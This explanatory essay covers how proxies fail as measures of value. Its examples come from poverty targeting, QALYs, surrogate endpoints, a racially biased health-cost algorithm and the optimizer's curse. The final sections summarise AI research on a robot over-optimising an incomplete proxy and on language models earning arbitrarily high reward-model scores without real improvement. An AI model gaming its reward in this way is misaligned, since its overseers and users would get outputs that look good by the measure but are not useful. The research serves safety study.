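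Alatas and colleagues conclude that the lists differed mainly because villagers had a different idea of poverty, rather than because they knew too little about each other's consumption. Among households with the same score on the test, villagers still tended to rank those with higher consumption as richer, so they knew things that the formula missed. The researchers cannot completely rule out gaps in the villagers' information, though. For example, people may treat schooling as a sign of consumption and give it too much weight.

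Their conclusion seems right, partly because the facilitator asked which household was "better off", not which consumed less. A widow who eats as well as her neighbour this month may have less earning power, and a family with powerful relatives has someone to turn to if the harvest fails. Jenkins's definition of wealth can include these claims on future resources, but a month's consumption leaves them out. By ranking the widow as poorer, the villagers may have come closer to measuring wealth than the government did.

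Villagers also ranked large households as better off than small ones with the same consumption per person. This adjustment looks more like a correction to the government's own measure. Eight people can share a stove and a roof, so each can live better than someone who spends the same amount alone. A government that cared only about living standards should probably make the same adjustment.

So some of the 33% error rate reflects real mistakes, such as those tired people make at the end of a meeting, and some counts as error only if the aim is to reach people with low consumption per person. That aim suits a programme meant to feed people next month better than one meant to protect them from future hardship. The satisfaction results don't show which aim is right, because a village could be content with a list that neglected an unpopular family. Alatas and colleagues looked for discrimination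 against ethnic minorities and found none. Meetings tended to rank minorities as slightly poorer than others with the same consumption.

The payment was also only $3, and people had no time to learn how to influence the result. Larger or repeated payments would give them more reason to try, whether by hiding a motorcycle from a surveyor or by lobbying their neighbours.

### Predicting poverty from phones and satellites

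Both methods take time, because somebody has to visit every home or hold a meeting in every village. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, Togo needed to find its poorest people quickly and had no comprehensive register of households. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports in *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer* that more than half of the population was living below the international poverty line.

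*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) studies the solution Togo adopted. It resembles a proxy means test but uses phone use instead of roofs and motorcycles. Researchers surveyed some people about their living standards and trained an algorithm to recognise patterns of phone use that went with poverty. They could then score other subscribers without visiting them, and the programme used the scores to allocate millions of dollars in aid.

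Aiken and colleagues conclude that phone data can improve the targeting of aid. The method is fast, but they estimate that its exclusion errors were 9% to 35% higher than they would have been with methods that need a full register. If a register-based method missed 40 of every 100 poor people, phone data would miss between 44 and 54. Togo had no register, so the comparison is hypothetical, and a government in an emergency might reasonably accept the extra errors. People without a phone are a separate problem, because the algorithm has no records to score them with.

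An algorithm like this also uses the definition of poverty in its training survey. If the survey measures consumption, even a perfectly accurate algorithm would rate the widow and her better-connected neighbour as equally poor.

### Why predictions understate extremes

Predictions of wealth or consumption are also usually too high for the poor and too low for the rich, whether they come from phone records, satellite images or a list of possessions. This happens because the method predicts something close to the average for people who look alike in the data. Among the ten families with brick houses, the two poor families get a figure that is too high and the other eight get one that is too low. The error P − V therefore tends to be positive when V is low and negative when V is high.

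The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation the predictors explain. If an ordinary regression explains a share R² of the variation, a household's prediction is on average only R² times as far from the mean as its true value. For example, a formula for the logarithm of consumption might explain 48% of the variation, the same share as the Indonesian formulas. If one household consumes four times as much as another, this formula will typically predict that the first consumes about twice as much, because 4^0.48 ≈ 1.95.

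Shrinking every score towards the average by the same proportion does not change the order of households, so a programme that pays the 30% with the lowest scores would choose the same ones. The programme makes wrong choices because the formula lacks some information.

The same formula can undercount the poor, even though it is right on average. Suppose 20% of households are below the poverty line, and the logarithms of actual and predicted consumption both follow a bell curve. Only about 11% of households would have predictions below the line, so a government using them would estimate that it had only a little over half as many poor households as it really did.

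Estimates of a programme's effect can shrink in the same way. Suppose a cash grant raises consumption by 10%, and recipients' phone use or possessions change by as much as they normally differ between households whose consumption differs by 10%. Predicted consumption would then rise by less than 5%. Shrinkage causes this bias because it removes part of every real difference, whereas random noise in a consumption survey would affect households with and without the grant alike and average out. Researchers can correct for shrinkage if they know how strong it is, but the strength they measured by comparing households may not apply to changes within one household.

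The estimated effect of a grant also depends on what people buy. If a family spends the money on food and school fees, a satellite image of its house will look the same as before, and the estimate could be close to zero. If it buys a metal roof instead, the family could appear much wealthier, even if it has less to eat.

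## How well do the usual measures of health work?

Much of what researchers know about people's health comes from asking them. Doctors and governments also use other proxies. They combine questionnaire answers with the public's preferences between states of health, monitor a bodily measure such as blood pressure, or add up the cost of a patient's care.

### One question about health

Many surveys include the question "In general, how would you rate your health?" and offer five answers, often from "excellent" to "poor". The answers predict who will die, even though respondents have to decide for themselves what health means. *Self-rated health and mortality* (Idler and Benyamini, 1997) reviews 27 studies. In nearly all of them, the answer predicted death even after researchers had accounted for specific illnesses and other known risks.

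DeSalvo, Bloser and colleagues (2006) later combined results from 22 studies in *Mortality prediction with a single general self-rated health question*. Compared with people who called their health excellent, those who called it good were 1.23 times as likely to die during a study. The figure was 1.44 for fair and 1.92 for poor. If 10 in 100 people who answered "excellent" died over some period, about 19 in 100 similar people who answered "poor" would die and 81 would survive. The question therefore helps to estimate how many people in a group will die, but an answer of "poor" is not a prognosis for the person who gives it.

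People may know things about their health that surveys do not record. *Self-rated health in late adolescence as a predictor for mortality* suggests family history, habits and early symptoms as examples. It also notes that in UK Biobank, a large British health study, poor self-rated health was the strongest predictor of death in men and the third strongest in women.

The link between self-rated health and mortality can last for decades. Bopp, Braun and colleagues (2012), in *Health Risk or Resource*, followed 8,251 Swiss people who had rated their own health in the late 1970s, and still found the link 30 years later. The evidence is more mixed for older people. Dramé, Cantegrit and Godaert (2023), in *Self-Rated Health as a Predictor of Mortality in Older Adults*, found no association in 6 of 26 studies.

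Comparing groups is harder, because people who give the same answer may have different standards. *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health*, a study of Indonesia, explains that poor people may report better health than rich people with equally severe problems, because the poor have learned to tolerate more. A government that compared the raw answers would then underestimate the health gap between rich and poor.

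Researchers try to correct for this with *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Suppose Karin and Lars both call their own health good. They then read about someone who enjoys life but has occasional pain and sometimes needs help. Karin calls that person's health good and Lars calls it fair. Karin is probably less healthy than Lars, because she rated her own health the same as that person's and he rated his higher.

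*Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* (Thune, Falk Erhag and colleagues, 2026) used four vignettes with about 2,900 Swedes aged 60 to 85. In the raw answers, women rated their health better than men who were similar in age, education, symptoms and number of diseases. After a statistical model used the vignettes to adjust for each group's standards for rating health, women appeared less healthy than similar men, and the apparent advantage of university graduates disappeared. A similar correction can also change how countries rank. *The impact of interpersonal reporting heterogeneity on cross-country differences* estimated how many healthy years people in eight European countries could expect after 50. Correcting for reporting styles moved Swedish men from fourth place to first.

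The correction assumes that people understand the descriptions in the same way and that they judge themselves by the standard they apply to the imaginary people. Only 55% of the Swedish respondents ranked the four imaginary people in the intended order, which casts some doubt on the first assumption. The reversal is therefore good evidence that comparing men's and women's raw answers is unreliable, but weaker evidence that women really were less healthy.

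Thune and colleagues suggest using raw answers to predict deaths and corrected answers to compare groups. This seems sensible, although *Cross-classification between self-rated health and health status* cites evidence that a poor rating predicts death more strongly in men than in women, and more strongly in people of low socio-economic status.

### From a questionnaire to a QALY

A health service choosing between a migraine drug and a cancer drug needs to know how much each improves health, and an answer like "fair" does not show that. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to use, measures benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in worse health counts as less.

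The calculation usually starts with EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, patients rate their problems in each area from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme, or unable to do it). The five ratings form a code for the patient's state. For example, a patient in state 23245 has slight problems with walking, moderate problems with washing and dressing, slight problems with usual activities, severe pain or discomfort, and extreme anxiety or depression.

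Patients describe their state, but members of the public decide how bad it is. In a *time trade-off* interview, someone imagines living in a particular state for ten years and then dying. The interviewer finds out how many years in full health, t, would seem equally good to them. The value of the state is

V = t/10.

If five healthy years seem as good to a person as ten years in a given state of health, that state has a value of 0.5. Death has a value of 0. If the person considers the state worse than death, the interviewer adds ten healthy years to the start of both lives. If a total of t healthy years then seems as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, the value is (t − 10)/10, which can be as low as −1.

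There are 3,125 possible states, far too many to ask about. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, interviewed 996 people in England. Each valued ten states and also chose the better state in seven pairs. A statistical model then estimated how much to subtract from 1 for each problem:

| | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Extreme or unable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
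| Mobility | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.207 | 0.274 |
| Self-care | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.164 | 0.203 |
| Usual activities | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.162 | 0.184 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.276 | 0.335 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.285 | 0.289 |

State 23245 therefore has a value of 1 − (0.058 + 0.080 + 0.050 + 0.276 + 0.289) = 0.247. Suppose a treatment reduces the patient's problems with self-care to slight, and both pain and anxiety to moderate. The new state, 22233, has a value of 0.654, so the patient gains 0.407 QALYs a year. Over five years this comes to 2.035 QALYs, if we count future years the same as this one. If the treatment costs £40,700 more than the alternative, each QALY gained costs £20,000.

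The public's answers provide the weights that were missing from the comparison between Ann, who walks well but hears badly, and Bob. But EQ-5D has no question about hearing, so Ann's poor hearing would count only if it affected one of the five areas, for example by making her anxious or stopping her from working.

### How much do the weights matter?

NICE never adopted these English weights, because independent reviewers had raised concerns about the data and the statistical model. For years it kept using weights from the 1990s, estimated for an older version of EQ-5D with three levels per question. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) then produced new weights from interviews with 1,200 adults across the UK. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026), NICE has used the new weights since 27 August 2026.

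In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 past decisions to see what difference the switch would make. For treatments outside cancer that improved patients' quality of life without extending it, such as drugs for migraine and psoriasis, the QALY gain fell by an average of 37.5% and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. The QALY gain from cancer drugs, which mostly extend life, rose by 12.5%. Only the way of scoring the treatments' effects on patients had changed.

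The new system gives most health states higher values, especially the worse ones. Suppose a drug improves a patient's state from 0.30 to 0.70, a gain of 0.40 QALYs a year. If the new values are 0.50 and 0.75, the gain is 0.25, or 37.5% less. A different drug that extends life by a year in the better state now adds 0.75 QALYs instead of 0.70.

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) argues that the new weights more accurately reflect what people care about today. This is plausible, since the interviews behind the old weights took place more than 30 years ago. However, *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, points out that changes in the questionnaire and the interview method may also have contributed to the differences between the old and new weights.

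The choice of weights matters most for very ill people. Cheng and colleagues applied both the English weights and the new UK weights to the same survey answers. The averages for all adults in England were almost identical, at 0.885 and 0.891. Among people who called their health very bad, the averages were 0.313 and 0.243.

### Whose preferences should count?

The main objection to QALYs is that healthy people judge conditions they have never had. They may imagine the shock of losing the use of their legs and overlook how people adapt. Devlin and colleagues give the usual defence that members of the public pay for the health service and may need it themselves.

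This is a good reason to let the public set priorities, but people in a time trade-off interview say what they would want for themselves, not what the health service should prioritise. As OHE explains, the two can differ. When asked how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many people prefer improving quality of life to extending life, but the weights that NICE adopted in 2026 tend to favour extending life.

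The objection is most serious for disabled people. With the new weights, adults in England whose long-standing illness limits their activities have an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.956 for other adults. Ten extra years of life at these values would count as 6.86 QALYs for someone in the first group and 9.56 for someone in the second. A health service with a strict limit on the cost per QALY might therefore pay for a life-saving drug for the second person but refuse it to the first.

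One response is to ask disabled people to rate their own lives, since their ratings may be much higher than other people expect. If this raises the value of living with a condition from 0.6 to 0.9, ten more years with the condition count as 9 QALYs instead of 6, which helps disabled people who need a drug to stay alive. But curing the condition then gains only 0.1 QALYs a year instead of 0.4, so treatments for the disability itself become harder to justify. The 2026 switch did this to some treatments, and NICE accepts that people with certain chronic and disabling conditions could lose out.

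Defenders of QALYs reply that QALYs compare the effects of treatments, not the worth of people, and that ignoring quality of life would give no credit for relieving pain. This reply is convincing for pain relief but does not answer the objection about saving lives. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that evaluates drugs, reports a second measure that gives every added year of life the same value for all patients. But this measure counts ten added years in good health the same as ten in severe pain, although nearly any patient would prefer the first.

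NICE instead multiplies QALY gains by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition causes a large enough loss of future health. With the lower multiplier, the gain of 2.035 in the earlier example would become 2.44. This gives severely ill patients higher priority, but it also adds another value judgement to those already in the weights.

### When a marker stands in for survival

Finding out how a drug affects survival can take years, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*. This is a laboratory or clinical measure used in place of a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Tumour size is a common one in cancer trials.

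The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known warning about surrogates. Doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The researchers first gave patients the drugs and then randomised only those whose extra beats had responded, so the treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate before the comparison began.

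Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The explanation is that a drug can affect survival without going through the marker. These are the main causal paths:

- Drug → fewer extra beats → fewer deaths
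- Drug → new, dangerous heart rhythms → more deaths
- Damaged heart → extra beats
- Damaged heart → more deaths

Doctors hoped that the first path was the important one. But the last two could produce the correlation between extra beats and deaths even if the beats were harmless. Suppressing the beats would then not help the patient, who would still face the danger of the second path.

An invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group illustrates how a drug can improve a marker, raise the death rate and leave the correlation between them intact:

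| | Placebo: patients | Placebo: deaths | Drug: patients | Drug: deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent extra beats | 500 | 60 (12%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |
| Few extra beats | 500 | 20 (4%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 108 |

In both groups, the risk of death is 8 percentage points lower for patients with few extra beats. The drug moves 400 patients into this safer row, but it also adds 6 percentage points to the risk in each row, so total deaths rise from 80 to 108. Someone who knew only the placebo results and the drug's effect on heartbeats would have predicted 48 deaths.

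The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). He wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome as well. The surrogate has to be related to the outcome, and it also has to capture the treatment's whole effect. If T is the outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment, the second condition is

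P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment they received should not change our estimate of their risk. The invented drug fails this test because patients with few extra beats have a 4% risk of death on placebo and 10% on the drug.

Prentice's condition is hard to use in practice because checking it requires a trial that recorded deaths, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. In addition, a surrogate that meets the condition for one drug may fail it for another with different side effects. Researchers therefore also compare many trials to see whether drugs that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

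Blood pressure does well in comparisons of this kind. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) combined 123 trials with about 614,000 participants. Lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 10 millimetres of mercury reduced strokes by 27% and deaths by 13%. The trials tested several types of drug that lower blood pressure in different ways, so the benefit probably came from the lower pressure rather than from some other effect of one drug.

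Even so, blood pressure does not capture all of a drug's effects. Ettehad and colleagues found that beta blockers, which slow the heart, prevented fewer strokes than other blood pressure drugs. A doctor can be fairly confident that lowering a patient's high blood pressure will help, but should not choose between two drugs only by how far they lower it.

### Surrogates in drug approval

In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began approving some drugs early if they improved a surrogate that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. People with a fatal illness and no other treatment had good reason to accept the uncertainty. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for judging surrogates, reports that regulators have since used surrogates far beyond such cases. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*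 (2026) reports that the FDA has approved more than 300 drugs through this accelerated route.

Cancer drugs account for many of the approvals based on surrogates. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counted about 194 such approvals from 1992 to 2019. In about a third of them, the FDA accepted the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer, and in those cases the evidence linking it to survival was often weak or absent.

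Later trials often fail to show that drugs approved on a surrogate help people live longer. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* describes an earlier analysis of cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2012, 67% of them on a surrogate. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* gives figures that appear to come from the same analysis. Of 36 drugs approved on surrogates, 18 had failed to improve survival in randomised trials after a median of 4.4 years and 13 still had unknown effects, leaving five that had been shown to improve survival.

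Some of the other 31 drugs may still have helped patients. A trial can miss a survival benefit if patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug, and some drugs may make people feel better without extending their lives. But patients and health services were paying for most of these drugs without good evidence that they extended life.

The 2026 review covers Alzheimer's disease, where the surrogate is the amount of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Trials of two drugs illustrate why a surrogate needs checking for each type of treatment. Lecanemab clears amyloid from the brain, and in a trial of 1,795 people, patients who took it declined by 0.45 points less over 18 months than the placebo group, on an 18-point scale (van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, 2023, *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*). Verubecestat reduces the production of amyloid, but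 in its trial it did not slow the disease, and patients who took it did worse on some tests of thinking and daily functioning (Egan, Kost and colleagues, 2019, *Randomized Trial of Verubecestat for Prodromal Alzheimer's Disease*).

### Spending as a measure of need

Health-care cost is a tempting proxy for illness because sick people usually need more care, and insurers already record what they pay. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted what a patient's care would cost the next year from one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs.

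The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could recommend them for it.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic consideration, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes, so the difference was not just in how many diagnoses doctors had recorded.

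The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. People may get less care because they cannot take time off work or reach a clinic, because they distrust doctors, or because doctors treat them differently. In each case, an algorithm that predicts cost will give them lower scores. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because their care does cost less.

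In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the hospital's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also tested a less drastic change, training new algorithms on the same information to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Chronic conditions are still a proxy for need, since doctors cannot record a condition in someone who never sees them. This may be one reason the change raised the share of Black patients less than the simulation did.

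The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores would have had. The company then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost instead, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

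This experiment is good evidence that a company can fix most of the problem without collecting new data. It is weaker evidence about what hospitals did next, because the researchers tested the new version on stored records. In 2024 the US government issued a rule requiring health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools. The rule does not show that the tools have changed, and outsiders cannot easily check because the algorithms are commercial products.

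### Why some of these measures worked

Some measures failed as proxies for health even though they correlated strongly with it. Extra heartbeats predicted death, for example, and the cost of care rises with illness. The more successful proxies had passed a test that resembled their intended use.

Doctors want to know what will happen if they lower a patient's blood pressure, and researchers have lowered it in hundreds of thousands of people and counted the deaths. Before the arrhythmia trial, the evidence on extra heartbeats came mainly from observing who died, which could not show what a drug would do. Answers to the question about general health have predicted deaths in dozens of studies, so they are a reasonable way to predict deaths in similar people. Those studies did not test whether men and women mean the same thing by "good", and the vignettes suggest that they don't. The cost algorithm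 predicted cost accurately, but hospitals used it to find the people who most needed help.

Nobody can test the weights in a QALY against a later outcome in the same way, because the weights express what people prefer. A health service can still repeat its calculation with a different set of weights, as Biz and colleagues did. If a drug is good value with both sets, the choice between them does not matter for that decision. If it is good value with only one, the health service has to decide which preferences to follow.

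## When does the best choice by the proxy serve the value?

Choosing by a proxy can go badly even when the proxy correlates with the value, as it did with the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats. Whether the option with the best reading is good also depends on the pattern of the proxy's errors and how extreme a reading people select.

### The favourable case

Suppose a health service is choosing one of ten exercise programmes. Each programme's true benefit, V, is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A small trial gives each programme a score, P, which equals V plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

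If a programme scores p, our estimate of its benefit has to balance two facts. Few programmes are far from average, and few errors are large. The probability that the true benefit is v is proportional to

exp(−(v − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(−(p − v)²/2τ²).

This is highest when (v − μ)/σ² = (p − v)/τ². The product is another bell curve, so its peak is also its mean, and solving for v gives the expected benefit:

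E[V | P = p] = μ + r(p − μ), where r = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

r is the reliability of the score, the share of its variation that is not error. If r is 0.5, a programme that scores 4 points above average is probably actually about 2 points above average. If the scores are too high by a known amount on average, we first subtract that amount from p. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) give this more general formula in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*.

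Predictions such as Togo's poverty scores have in effect already gone through this step, but raw scores have not and therefore overstate how far the options are from the average.

Now suppose the health service picks the programme with the highest score. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is on average eₙ standard deviations above the mean, where eₙ is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The correlation between V and P is ρ = √r, and the scores have a standard deviation of σ/ρ. On average, then:

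- the highest score is μ + eₙσ/ρ;
- the programme with that score has a true benefit of μ + ρ² × eₙσ/ρ = μ + ρeₙσ;
- the best programme has a true benefit of μ + eₙσ.

Choosing by the proxy therefore gives, on average, ρ times the gain from a perfect choice. With ten programmes and a correlation of 0.7, the chosen programme is on average 1.08 standard deviations better than a random one, compared with 1.54 for the best. This is a good result given that slightly over half of the variation in the score is error.

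Having more options to choose from can also make up for a poor measure. Using the same score to choose among 50 similar programmes gives an average gain of 1.57, slightly more than a perfect choice among ten would give.

These are averages over many choices, and a single choice can turn out much worse. In the table of five households, money and wealth had a correlation of 0.68. Someone who used money to pick the wealthiest household would choose E, whose wealth is $50,000 above average. The wealthiest household, D, is $190,000 above average, so this choice achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain.

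### Why the winner disappoints

The highest of the ten scores is on average 2.20 standard deviations of V above the mean. A health service that believed this score would expect about twice the gain it gets. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Each score is right on average, but the highest one is more likely to belong to a programme that was lucky in its trial.

The effect does not depend on bell curves. Let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. Then

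P(c) − V(c) ≥ P(c) − V(b) ≥ P(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c scores at least as high as b. If the scores are unbiased, the last difference is zero on average, so the first difference, the disappointment, is zero or more on average.

Picking the option with the highest score adds no bias when all the scores have the same error. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose scores are each too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the higher score usually overstates the value. If the errors are always the same, both scores are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the errors average out to zero.

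Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated the effect for 5,610 highway projects in California from 2000 to 2014. The state's transport department used bids as a proxy for final costs and chose the lowest bid for 86% of the projects. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion, and the projects cost $27.65 billion. Using their model, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute about 67% of the $2.77 billion overrun to selection and about 24% to a general tendency to bid too low.

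These shares are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 82% for selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated the bias from 131 projects with only one bidder, where the department had no bids to choose between, and assumed it was the same for other projects. If contractors bid more aggressively when they have rivals, some of what the model attributes to selection is really bias. Still, a department that blamed the whole overrun on dishonest or optimistic contractors would probably be wrong. Combining each bid with the department engineers' cost estimate would have reduced the total gap between forecast and actual cost to $0.63 billion.

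### When the correction changes the choice

If the ten scores are equally reliable, the formula doesn't change their order, so the health service picks the same programme but expects less benefit from it. The lower estimate can still affect whether it should run any programme, since the best one may cost more than its corrected benefit is worth.

The correction can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the average benefit is 5. One programme scores 10 in a small trial with a reliability of 0.5, and another scores 8 in a large trial with a reliability of 0.9.

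| | Score | Reliability | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small trial | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 |
| Large trial | 8 | 0.9 | 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7 |

The second programme is the better choice, although its score is lower.

Correcting only the average bias can make choices worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with two groups of ten options. In the first group, the options differ a lot and their scores are precise but 2 points too high on average. In the second, the options hardly differ and their scores are extremely noisy but only 0.1 too high on average. Subtracting the average bias lowers the first group's scores much more, so an option from the second group is chosen more often, and the expected value of the chosen option falls by about 0.4. The full correction avoids this because it gives very little weight to the noisy scores.

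Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the probabilities for the correction should come from. In the exercise example, the correction requires knowing the average benefit and the reliability of each score. Sometimes these can be roughly estimated from the scores themselves. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introductory blog post, describes ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One label, 50, is exact. The other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die.

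The box with exactly 50 coins is a slightly better choice than the box labelled 60, even though the latter looks best. The nine labels have a standard deviation of about 8.5, and the dice alone would produce about 8.2, so the estimated reliability is only 1 − 8.2²/8.5², or about 0.07. The labels average 48.6, so the corrected estimate for the box labelled 60 is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4 coins. The nine labelled boxes in fact held 45 coins each. Nine labels are too few to estimate reliability precisely, but a rough estimate was enough to identify the better box in this case.

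### When the proxy leaves something out

In the favourable case, the error was unrelated to V. This assumption fails when a proxy counts only part of a value and the parts compete for the same resources.

Suppose a clinic divides a budget of 10 between mobility care, m, and hearing care, h. Its patients' health is V = ln m + ln h, so each extra unit of either kind of care helps less than the last. The clinic measures its success by m alone.

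| Mobility care (m) | Hearing care (h) | Health (V) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the clinic starts with m = 1, its measure and its patients' health both improve as m rises to 5. After that, health gets worse as the measure improves. Beyond m = 9 the patients are worse off than at the start, and V falls without limit as m approaches 10. Data only from clinics with m between 1 and 5 would show that more mobility care always went with better health, and would give no warning of the decline.

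Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person gives a robot a proxy that counts some of the attributes the person cares about and omits at least one. They make these assumptions:

- All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so there is a limit to how far they can all rise together.
- The person's utility, V, rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it counts.
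- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of possible states with V of at least u is compact (closed and bounded) for every u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, a robot that keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whichever attributes the proxy counts and however the robot pursues it, because as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can give up some of it to get more of a counted one.

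Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. The total value across all four eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two the proxy counted.

The result depends heavily on the third assumption, which is more plausible for health than for wealth. Extra mobility care cannot make up for a complete lack of hearing care. But if wealth is simply money plus the value of a house, a household that sells its house to maximise its money is exactly as wealthy as before, apart from fees. Maximising money then does not make the household wealthier, but it does little harm. The fourth assumption also limits the harm to health. V falls without limit in the clinic example only because of the logarithm, and going without hearing care is bad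 for a real patient but not infinitely bad.

### When a few errors are enormous

A proxy can count everything and still fail if its errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose V has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a large number of treatments. Trials measure V perfectly, except that one result in 1,000 contains a clerical mistake that adds 10. The scores have a correlation of 0.95 with V. The table compares them with scores that have normal errors and a correlation of only 0.7.

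| Treatments that score above | Average V with normal errors (ρ = 0.7) | Average V with rare mistakes (ρ = 0.95) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 0.13 |

At low thresholds, the scores with rare mistakes are better, as we would expect from their correlation. But very few treatments are good enough to score above 4 without a mistake, so about 97% of the scores above 4 are mistakes, and the treatments that received them are no better than average. We couldn't see this from the correlation because it depends mostly on ordinary treatments.

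In this example, the correction can change the choice even though the trials measured every treatment the same way. A score of 10 almost certainly belongs to an average treatment with a clerical mistake, while a score of 3 is almost certainly right, so someone who knew about the mistakes would pick the treatment that scored 3.

The mistakes here are all the same size, so a threshold well above 10 would start to select good treatments again. Heavy-tailed errors have no typical size, and a higher threshold does not get past them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that as the threshold rises, the average V of the selected options returns to the average of all options. Strong selection then achieves nothing, though it does no harm compared with choosing at random. The theorem assumes that:

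- the error is independent of V;
- V has a finite mean;
- the error is *subexponential*, which means roughly that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them accounts for nearly all of it;
- very high values of V are sufficiently rarer than very large errors.

They also prove that if V has no upper limit, and the error is independent of V and has a light enough tail, as with a bell curve, then the average V of the selected options rises without limit.

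Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language model training. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's judgements to rate answers, and usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not guarantee an improvement if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because the trained model could get an arbitrarily high average score while being no more useful than the original.

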